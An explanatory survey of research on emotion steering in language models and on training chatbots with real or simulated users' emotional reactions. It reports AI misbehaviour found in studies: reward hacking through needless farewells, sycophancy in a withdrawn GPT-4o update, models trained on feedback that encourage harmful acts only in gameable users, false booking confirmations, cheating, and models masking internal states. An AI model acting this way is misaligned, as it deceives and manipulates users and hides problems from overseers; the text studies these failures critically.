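A developer who only wants a sadder poem needs to know whether readers notice the sadness and whether the poem still makes sense. Diallo and colleagues had 190 people rate the emotional intensity and comprehensibility of texts, both from 0 to 7. Each participant read 48 texts generated from one of 19 prompts, such as "Describe a piece of art". The texts covered six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35 and appeared in random order.

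The earlier comparison with a classifier mainly covered the highest strength. The ratings at lower strengths show what the emotion costs in clarity:

| Target emotion | Rating | Strength 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Intensity | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.36 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.91 | 5.66 | 5.16 | 5.00 |
| Disgust | Intensity | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.66 | 3.47 |
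| Fear | Intensity | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.50 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.79 | 5.69 | 5.22 | 4.90 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend a steering strength of about 0.15, beyond which the text becomes harder to understand. But at that strength readers saw only mild anger, disgust and fear, and most of the increase in emotion came at higher strengths. Going from 0.15 to 0.25 more than doubled the intensity of disgust and lowered comprehensibility by about one point, which some users would accept for a horror story. Going on to 0.30 lowered comprehensibility by another 1.2 points and added almost no disgust. The best setting therefore depends on the emotion and the purpose. It also depends on how many layers engineers steer. The researchers added the vectors at every layer, and the same strength has a different effect with fewer layers.

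Steering failed for surprise, whose rating fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength. A shortage of examples doesn't explain this, since the researchers had 5,839 comments labelled as surprise and only 814 labelled as fear, for which steering worked well.

The vectors also affected emotions other than the ones they were named for. At a strength of 0.25, texts steered towards disgust got an average anger rating of 2.97 from readers, and texts steered towards anger got 2.95. Either vector could therefore be used to produce an angry text, but the disgust vector would add more disgust. Unlike the readers' ratings, the classifier's scores mostly rose only for the target emotion, although its disgust scores also rose for texts steered towards anger.

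Individual readers differed a great deal. Diallo and colleagues measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if all readers gave each text the same score. It was between 0.24 and 0.43 for single readers, excluding surprise, and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the averages of ten readers. The average rating is thus fairly reliable, but it is of little use for predicting whether a particular user will find a reply sad.

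### When the content changes with the tone

Steering towards an emotion changed the facts in one of Diallo and colleagues' own examples, although they describe style as a filter that changes only the phrasing. They prompted the model to describe a typical day in the life of a family in the 1980s. The unsteered output had a father in a suit and tie, spaghetti and meatballs for dinner, and perhaps a board game. The output steered towards anger had children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and a mother without a washing machine. In the output steered towards sadness, the father had a badly paid factory job.

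The family is fictional, so none of this is false. But steering the student's letter to the teacher towards anger could add invented grievances, as explicitly asking for anger can, and ratings of emotion and comprehensibility wouldn't reveal them.

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* did measure changes in meaning. It compared steered and unsteered answers from Qwen2.5-7B, using a program that scores the similarity of two texts and GPT-4o's judgement of how well the meaning survived:

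| Strength | Emotion score (0–100) | Text similarity | Meaning preserved, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The researchers call the loss at the highest strength noticeable but controllable. How much of it comes from steering is unclear. The unsteered answer scores a perfect 1.000 because it is compared with itself. Because the model's word selection is partly random, two unsteered answers to the same question would also differ, and the similarity between them would be a fairer baseline. People rated only a small sample of the texts, mainly to check GPT-4o's scoring, so the study can't show at what strength readers would notice a decline.

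The method adds its vector at the model's last layer, where the researchers believe emotions are easiest to separate. That choice limits what the vector can do. After the last layer, the model only has to score the words. If $w_i$ is the list of numbers it uses to score word $i$, then, apart from a final rescaling, the steered score is

$$w_i \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w_i \cdot h + \alpha\,(w_i \cdot v)$$

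The second term is a bonus that depends on the word and the emotion but not on the text so far. Affect-LM added the same kind of bonus in 2017. A modern model is much better at continuing a sentence, which may be why its text is more coherent, but the vector can change how the model represents the situation only indirectly, once an emotional word has become part of the text. A vector added in an earlier layer passes through further processing, which gives it more ways to affect the output.

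The researchers also tried their method on 500 mental health consultations, using a small network to set the vector and its strength for each case. In scoring by a model, the emotional richness of Qwen2.5-7B's replies rose from 66.1 to 78.8, while professionalism and completeness hardly changed. In their example, a user finds life meaningless and is deeply tired of the daily routine. The ordinary reply warns that such feelings may harm mental health if they persist. The steered reply is much more sympathetic and adds that the feeling "does not mean there is something wrong with you". The user's two sentences are too little to support this comforting claim, and a person with untreated depression might later wish that the reply had kept the warning. The printed replies are cut short, so the full steered reply may have included one.

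### Distress that nobody requested

Emotional text can also appear when neither the user nor the developer wants it. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied models that express distress after repeated failure. They gave nine models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution, and told them that each answer was wrong. The rejection was neutral in some versions ("No, that's not right. Try again.") and aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic in others. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion. A second model rescored 260 replies and came within one point on 78% of them, but the scores included no human ratings.

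Google's Gemma and Gemini models stood out. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma-3-27B reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for every model from another family. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Some replies were coherent apologies for "absolutely abysmal performance", while others became incoherent, with capital letters and rows of sad faces.

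To find out where the distress came from, Soligo and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They cut off Gemma's distressed replies early, while the text was still neutral, had Claude paraphrase them to remove Gemma's style, and had six models continue them. Before assistant training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved much alike. Afterwards, Qwen and OLMo expressed less distress and Gemma expressed more. On number puzzles, the share of Gemma's continuations that introduced strong frustration rose from 2% to 6% with this training. The researchers couldn't examine Google's training process, so they don't know which part was responsible.

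The researchers then tried to remove Gemma's distress through training. First they added reassurance to the prompts, telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that both finding a solution and proving there was none would be "wins". This lowered the average frustration in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. They kept only the calmest replies and deleted the reassurance from the prompts, which left examples of Gemma staying calm without being told to.

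Supervised fine-tuning on 650 of these calm replies didn't reduce the distress, but direct preference optimisation cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. It used 280 pairs, each with a calm reply and a frustrated reply to the same question. A plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate the calm replies, whereas preference optimisation also makes the frustrated ones less likely.

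The improvement extended beyond the number puzzles used in training. Gemma's replies were also calmer when users rejected its answers to factual questions, and when another model was used to provoke it with threats and dismissive remarks. Its scores in mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall. But the training did not teach Gemma to recover once its replies had become distressed. When the researchers had it continue replies that were already extremely distressed, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more.

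### A change of state or of expression?

The trained Gemma may be calm because training weakened its internal representation of distress, or because training only stopped that representation from affecting its words. The difference matters because Claude has cheated while sounding composed. If a representation of desperation can drive a model to cut corners without affecting its tone, then training the tone could hide the warning sign without removing its cause.

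Soligo and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that training changed Gemma's internal state. First, they repeated the training on only some layers. Training only layers 30 to 35 reduced the distress almost as much as training all of them, while training only layer 40 and later did little. If training just blocked distressed words right before output, training the later layers should have been enough. Second, they measured emotion in the middle layers' activations and found significantly less of it after training. This held even when the model was processing highly frustrated text, so the calmer wording of the trained model's own replies can't be the whole explanation.

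Neither result settles the matter. A block can be in layer 32 as well as in layer 50, so the first result is better evidence of where the change has to happen than of what the change is. The second result relies on a measure of how strongly the activations favour particular words. Training could lower this measure by breaking the link between distress and distressed words, even if some other trace of distress remained.

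As a more demanding test, researchers could give both versions of Gemma programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, and compare how often they cheat or give up. If the trained version sounded calm but cheated as often as before, training would have changed little beyond how it expresses emotion. If it also cheated less, that would support a change in its internal state, provided that the original version's cheating was linked to distress. Researchers could also steer both versions with a vector for desperation. A strong response in the trained version would mean that the mechanism behind distress is intact and that failure triggers it less often. The 38% of continuations that stayed distressed already suggest this.

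Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to mask its internal representations, a form of deception that might spread to other behaviour. They would prefer models to show such states openly, and they suggest monitoring the emotion vectors for spikes in desperation or panic. Soligo and colleagues share the concern but think it applies more to future models, because Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest to them that it may be unable to manage its output strategically. They also think training that avoids the instability from the start would be better than their own fix.

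### Functional emotions, feelings and moods

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The term does not imply subjective experience. If a vector raises the rate of blackmail, that is evidence about what causes the blackmail, not about whether the model feels anything.

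Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional" claims too much. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, but they argue that an emotion has two functions:

1. It interprets a situation flexibly, so that the same event can frighten one person and excite another.
2. It reorganises processing for a while. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions about threats.

On the first point, they grant that Claude's representations respond to context, but they object that each emotion has one consistent vector, whereas brain imaging has found no consistent pattern for each human emotion. A fixed "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of what the word means. But the consistency comes at least partly from the method. Averaging over many stories yields one vector per emotion however much the stories differ, so the vector's existence doesn't show that the model represents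 every case of fear the same way.

Their second objection, that they see no evidence of a sustained change in how the model processes information, is harder to answer, because the study measured what the model wrote and chose. They also state that the model's attention does not narrow. That claim would need its own measurement, because a language model's attention, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next one, depends on its activations. Researchers could steer a model with "afraid" and check whether it gives more weight to threatening parts of a long message, or whether it reasons more briefly before acting. Until somebody finds such effects and shows that they last, "emotion concept" is the safer description.

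The evidence does not support a persistent mood in Russell's sense either, because Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow the current text. When the model writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking the assistant's when the story ends.

The conversation itself, rather than a mood, could explain why Gemma's distress grows over eight turns. On every turn, the model processes the whole exchange again, including its own earlier apologies, and it tends to continue distressed text with more distressed text. Researchers could test this by replacing Gemma's earlier replies with calm ones that contain the same wrong answers and checking whether the distress disappears.

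## Training on the emotional reactions of real users

With prompts and emotion vectors, someone has to choose the emotion in advance. Developers can instead let users' reactions determine how the model should sound. They pick a reaction that seems to express approval, such as a laugh or a heart emoji, and train the model to write replies that get more of it.

### From a reaction to a reward

The developer records each reply, the conversation before it and the user's reaction, and turns the reaction into a number, such as 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new replies that no user has reacted to, so the developer first trains a reward model to predict that number. The predictions then serve as the reward.

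The procedure assumes that the reply caused the reaction. If the student leaves a heart because a friend has just called with good news, the procedure still attributes the heart to the reply. As with smiles, pooling many users' reactions doesn't remove systematic errors. For instance, people who leave a conversation in a good mood may put a heart on whatever reply comes last.

Laughter and sentiment in a user's messages are implicit feedback, because the user is talking to the chatbot and not rating it, while a thumbs-up is an explicit rating. A heart falls between the two, since the user chooses it deliberately but may mean "thank you" or "goodbye" rather than "good answer". All of these signals come from ordinary chat, so a company can collect them from millions of people without the cameras or sensors needed to record smiles and brain activity.

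### Sentiment, laughter and conversation length

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) extracted rewards from what people typed to chatbots. They put more than 40 small dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and model replies. They then trained new models on this fixed record so they could examine the new models before letting anyone talk to them.

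Instead of a separate reward model, they used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each possible next word will eventually bring:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the next word, $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the conversation with that word added. The discount $\gamma$, set at 0.5, makes later rewards count for less. When the data are fixed, taking the maximum is a problem because it favours estimates that are too high. The model chooses among 20,000 words, and most of them never appeared at that point in the record, so their estimates are guesses.

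The researchers countered this by using the lowest of five estimates and penalising departures from the original language model. Without the penalty, the model asked a question in every reply and filled the 30-token limit with sentences such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite.

The reward combined seven signals. Suppose the third of a chatbot's four replies in a conversation is "You'll be fine! What subject was it?" One student answers, "haha ok, it was maths." Another answers, "No, it's not fine, you don't know anything about my teacher." The weights below are rounded from the published ones. The values for sentiment, change in sentiment and similarity are invented, and the other values follow from the text.

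| Signal | Measure | Weight | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 for a question word, 0.5 for a question mark | 0.157 | 1 | 1 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs | 0.153 | 2 | 0 |
| Words elicited | Words in the user's answer | 0.148 | 5 | 11 |
| Sentiment | Weighted sum of the emojis that a program predicts for the answer | 0.142 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Change in sentiment | Whether the most positive moment follows the most negative | 0.142 | 1 | 0 |
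| Similarity | Closeness in meaning of the user's message and the reply | 0.138 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conversation length | $\gamma^{N-n}N$ for reply $n$ of $N$ | 0.120 | 2 | 2 |

For the first student, the reward is 0.157 + 0.306 + 0.738 + 0.057 + 0.142 + 0.083 + 0.240 = 1.72. For the second, it is 1.99. The angry answer gets a higher reward because it is longer, and each extra word adds more than the difference between neutral sentiment and a sentiment score of 1.

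Jaques and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled the counts before adding them. Dividing the word counts by 30 would reverse the ranking, giving the friendly answer 1.01 and the angry one 0.42. Readers can therefore learn little about what a reward favours from its published weights unless they also know the units. The description of the laughter rule is also incomplete. Taken literally, the rule counts two laughs in "I hate that", but laughter was so rare in the researchers' results that their program was probably stricter.

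In a second study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues checked about 30 candidate signals against the upvotes and downvotes that some users had given. Upvoted replies did not come from longer conversations, so the researchers dropped conversation length as a signal. They kept users' sentiment and laughter, each with a weight of 0.10, and gave a weight of 0.15 to each of two measures of avoiding repetition.

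Both studies also trained models on one signal at a time and had online workers talk to them. The workers rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, so the totals below can range from 5 to 35. The two studies started from different models.

| Signal used as the only reward | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.59 | 16.03 |
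| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Chatbot's questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | – |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Avoiding repetition | – | 15.48 |
| Chatbot's own sentiment | – | 12.05 |

Users' sentiment was the best signal in 2019. In 2020 it did about as well as votes, and the best signal was avoiding repetition, which has nothing to do with emotion. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 2.3 points, so most of the ranking is uncertain. More fundamentally, no trained model beat the original. The 2019 paper mentions this only in a footnote, and the figure of 18.59 comes from the appendix of the 2020 paper. Jaques and colleagues suspect that their small dataset led the models to repeat themselves, and accept that their rewards don't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

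The model trained to sound positive itself drew the most favourable reactions of all the single-signal models in 2020 but got the lowest ratings. One plausible reason is that people tend to return a friendly tone out of courtesy, even when they find the conversation dull.

### Predicting who will leave a heart

Six years after the first of these studies, Meta tried a similar idea on a commercial chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart, or "love" reaction, that people can leave by pressing and holding one of Meta AI's replies. The team chose it partly because it correlated with continued use. When the share of replies with hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The hearts may not have caused the continued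 use, since people who already like chatbots may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a program that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time and learn nothing. Han and colleagues therefore assembled a million conversations in which a tenth of the replies had one. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability of a heart, $p$, by minimising

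$$L = -\big[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise. The model, which they call P[Love], sees the reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Its scores overstate the real probability because hearts were so common in the training data. If the sampling changed only their frequency, it multiplied the odds of a heart by 111, and a score of 0.5 means a real chance of about 0.9%. The ranking of replies stays the same.

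On new conversations, P[Love] scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, none of them trained for love, its average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users.

The 85% comes from comparing replies from different conversations, so P[Love] could do well by recognising grateful users. It doesn't show that P[Love] can pick the better of two replies to the same message. The researchers investigated this with a public dataset of paired replies. When they deleted one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest, its accuracy at choosing between two replies fell by only about 3%. But people had labelled that dataset by comparing two replies to the same message, so the labels were about the reply itself. A heart can also reflect the user's mood or the stage of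 the conversation, and the experiment didn't include labels affected by such things.

### Combining love with helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues trained a larger Llama 3 model on three tasks at once: helpfulness, safety and love. Each task had its own messages and reward model. Professional annotators supplied the preferences for helpfulness and safety. For each message, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best one, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in every version, while the weight for love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

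Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million messages:

| Version | Weight for love | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

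Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one person may have written many of them. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

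The researchers report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages have no fixed meaning because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only differences between scores count. The aggressive version's average score is 0.25 points below the baseline's. If two replies differed by that much, annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. The loss per reply is modest, but it affects every user, whereas the extra hearts amount to 280 per million replies.

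### Why the chatbot said goodbye

The aggressive version started ending conversations that users wanted to continue. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered each message with a variation on "Bye! Take care". The moderate version responded to one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. P[Love] learned this pattern and gave high scores to warm farewells. But the pleasant conversation probably caused both the farewell and the heart, so adding a farewell to an unfinished conversation won't make a heart more likely. Training a model to produce something that merely accompanies approval is a form of reward hacking.

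Farewells can explain only a little of the 28% increase. The share of replies with "bye" rose by about two percentage points. Even if these added farewells received hearts twice as often as other replies, they would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2%. The rest must have come from other changes, most likely the warmer tone, although the model may also have learned farewells that don't contain "bye".

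The two versions trained for love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. That tendency would count against the better reply to the student in the first section, which ended by asking whether something else had happened. In one of Meta's examples, a user says that the day is going badly. The reply with the higher love score reassures the user that tough times are temporary and that help is available, but it leaves out the other reply's closing question, "What's on your mind?"

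P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues found that users gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. But a user who believes a wrong answer may also leave a heart, which gives the reward model the same label. The researchers concluded that the score was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

That conclusion is difficult to put into practice because a reply's tone and content change together. The love score seems to have been the only reward on the messages used for the love task, so a low helpfulness score couldn't reduce the reward for a cheerful but useless reply. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding love only when the helpfulness score is high enough. This should prevent most needless farewells, since warmth could no longer make up for being unhelpful. They didn't test this method, and it would discourage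 falsehoods only as far as the helpfulness model can recognise them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

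The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and incorporated more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

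A moderate change in the weights given to the main reward and to users' ratings can reverse which reply the model learns to give, even if the main reward itself stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward scores a flattering reply one point below a candid one, while users' ratings score it two points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.4). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.6 + 0.8).

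OpenAI published no weights and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. The account also comes from the company responsible, though it is unflattering. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI measured this by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are all close to what training had just increased. The results were therefore likely to be good whether the model had become more useful or only more flattering. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded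 well. It has since said that behavioural problems can block a release even when such trials look good.

User feedback also helped expose the problem, since OpenAI monitored it among other signals in the two days after the release. People can like individual replies and still object to how a chatbot behaves over several days. For this reason, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be hard, as Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals such as continued use are harder to predict from individual replies. Continued use is also an imperfect measure of considered judgement, because people may keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them.

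### Annoyance in the next message

Most users never press a feedback button, but many react in their next message, for example with "Great job!" or "No, that's wrong". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied these reactions in two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, where people were mostly testing and comparing models, and WildChat, where they used GPT models for everyday tasks. In 109 conversations, the researchers labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking for clarification.

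From the fifth message onwards, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. Automatic detection was unreliable. GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Even a correctly detected negative reaction can mislead, because it may have causes other than a bad reply. Suppose a student writes, "I failed the exam, what now?", gets advice on revision, and answers, "No! How do I tell my parents?" The student seems to be complaining about the answer, but didn't mention parents in the first message. If the student had instead written, "I still feel awful", the cause would be the exam, and the advice might have been excellent. A reward based on sentiment would penalise the reply in both cases.

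Liu and colleagues looked for such alternative causes in larger samples. Refusals made up under 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Requests that led to complaints were slightly worse written than random ones in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. The researchers conclude that most negative feedback comes from unsatisfying answers. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others in both collections, partly because users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

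To test the feedback as a training signal, they took requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o mini write new answers, either from the request alone or with the complaint in view. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers. Another version learned directly from the original replies, marked good or bad according to the user's reaction. The results with WildChat data were as follows, where MT-Bench has short questions and WildBench has longer, more complex ones:

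| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, marked good or bad | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

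Using the complaint helped most on the short questions but hurt on the complex ones, where both models did best with new answers to random requests. Those answers involved no feedback, so much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which interferes with following clear requests. In the student's case, the improved answer would explain how to talk to parents, and the model would learn to give it in response to a message that only mentions an exam. When a request is ambiguous, it might be better to train the model to ask what the user wants than to guess.

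### When only a few users are vulnerable

A developer might hope that sensible users outnumber those who reward harmful replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this hope with simulated users, since letting a model manipulate real people would be unethical. These simulated users stood in for people who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The next section covers simulated users whose reported feelings are the reward.

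In one of their settings, users asked a chatbot for advice as they would a therapist. Some were "gameable", meaning they might approve of harmful replies, such as encouragement to take drugs. The others approved of sound advice. Each conversation came with a short description of the user. The researchers repeatedly collected ratings and retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the rest appropriately.

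The majority offers no protection because the model doesn't have to treat everyone alike. In an invented example, every user gives +1 for the reply they like and −1 for the other:

| Policy | Average reward with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Advise everyone soundly | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encourage only the gameable users | 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00 |

If the model had to follow one rule for everyone, sound advice would score much higher. Once it can tell the groups apart, it can score slightly higher still by targeting the gameable users, without losing anything with the others. The experiment made the groups easier to tell apart by describing some users as gullible or overdependent, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without such wording. A real chatbot could pick up similar cues from a long conversation or from its memory of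 earlier ones.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples during training improved the test scores but had little effect on the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

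Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In one setting, the chatbot's attempts to book a ticket failed, and ordinary training taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. Filtering stopped the false claims, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

These experiments show what training can do if users give such feedback, but they don't measure how many real users give it. The researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies would be rewarded, and language models with simple instructions supplied the ratings. Later evidence from real users doesn't show how common such feedback is either, because it would not reveal a change limited to 2% of users. Meta reported hearts for whole versions and types of conversation, and OpenAI described a model that had become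 more sycophantic in general.

A company could look for targeting more directly by sending its chatbot the same request with different user histories, such as those of a student who distrusts the chatbot and one who depends on it. Some differences in the replies would be legitimate, since a lonely student may need gentler wording. But if the chatbot blamed the teacher only when answering the dependent student, the company would have found targeting that the average rating doesn't show.

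## Training on the emotions of simulated users

Real users rarely react to a chatbot's reply, and a heart reaction or a complaint doesn't show what prompted it. A simulated user can report a feeling after every reply, give reasons for it, and hold thousands of conversations with a partly trained model without hurting anyone. Training on these reports helps real people only if they would react roughly as the simulated users do.

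### From a fictional person to a reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a chatbot on such reports in *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards). The paper was published at ICLR 2026. Its simulated users come from SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), a framework for testing chatbots, and each has a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention.

A language model writes the persona from three lines of everyday conversation and a few character traits. It then writes the background, which covers what happened to the person, what they have already tried, and which kinds of reply will raise or lower their mood. The conversation then proceeds as follows:

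1. The policy writes a reply.
2. The simulator works out in words what the reply is meant to express, whether it fits the user's goal and hidden intention, and how the user feels about it.
3. It chooses a number from −10 to +10 and adds it to the user's emotion score, which ranges from 0 to 100.
4. It writes the user's next message in a tone that fits the new score. The message may hint at the hidden intention but must not reveal it.

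A user whose score reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye, and one whose score falls very low breaks off the conversation. Otherwise, the conversation ends after a fixed number of turns, which is ten according to the paper's main text and eight according to its appendix. If $e_T$ is the score at the end, the reward for the whole conversation is

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Suppose the simulator plays the student who failed the exam. The background adds that the teacher sighed when handing back the paper, and the goal is a heart-to-heart talk. Two of RLVER's hidden intentions would suit this story. The student may want to hear that they are not at fault, or may want help to reflect on what went wrong. With invented scores, the same three replies could have these effects:

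| What the chatbot does | Change, wants agreement | Score | Change, wants to reflect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| Sympathises and asks what happened | +4 | 54 | +4 | 54 |
| Points out that a sigh doesn't prove hatred | −5 | 49 | +5 | 59 |
| Offers to look at where the marks were lost | −4 | 45 | +8 | 67 |

The replies earn a reward of 0.45 from one student and 0.67 from the other. If the chatbot had called the teacher unfair in its last two replies, the rewards might have been 0.70 and 0.47. The policy isn't given the student's hidden intention, so it has to predict from the student's messages which approach will earn the higher reward.

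RLVER trains on 500 simulated users, spread almost evenly over eight hidden intentions. Of these, 66 want agreement that they are not at fault, and 57 want praise for what they did. Together they make up 24.6% of the users, the same share that *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives for users who seek validation. In the paper's experiments, this share affects how candid the trained model is.

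### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much a single update can change the model's behaviour. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model hold four conversations with the same user and reinforces its replies from the conversations that ended with a score above the group's average.

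With each algorithm, the researchers trained one version that replied directly and one that first wrote out its reasoning, which the user didn't see. A reply got no reward if it left out the required markers around the reasoning. In the prompt, the model's goal was to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. Like the reward, this instruction favors satisfaction in the moment.

The main test, the Sentient Benchmark, uses new simulated users who seek emotional support. A conversation fails if it ends with a score below 10. The researchers also tested everyday chat and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

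| Model | Support, average score | Support, failed | Everyday chat, average score | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8% |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2% |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6% |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4% |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 | – |

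In the kind of conversation it was trained on, the best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of mid-2025. It also improved in everyday chat but remained 21 points behind Gemini.

Reasoning helped with both algorithms. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained without it tended to settle on safe, generic phrases such as "I'm here for you", which show little understanding of the particular user.

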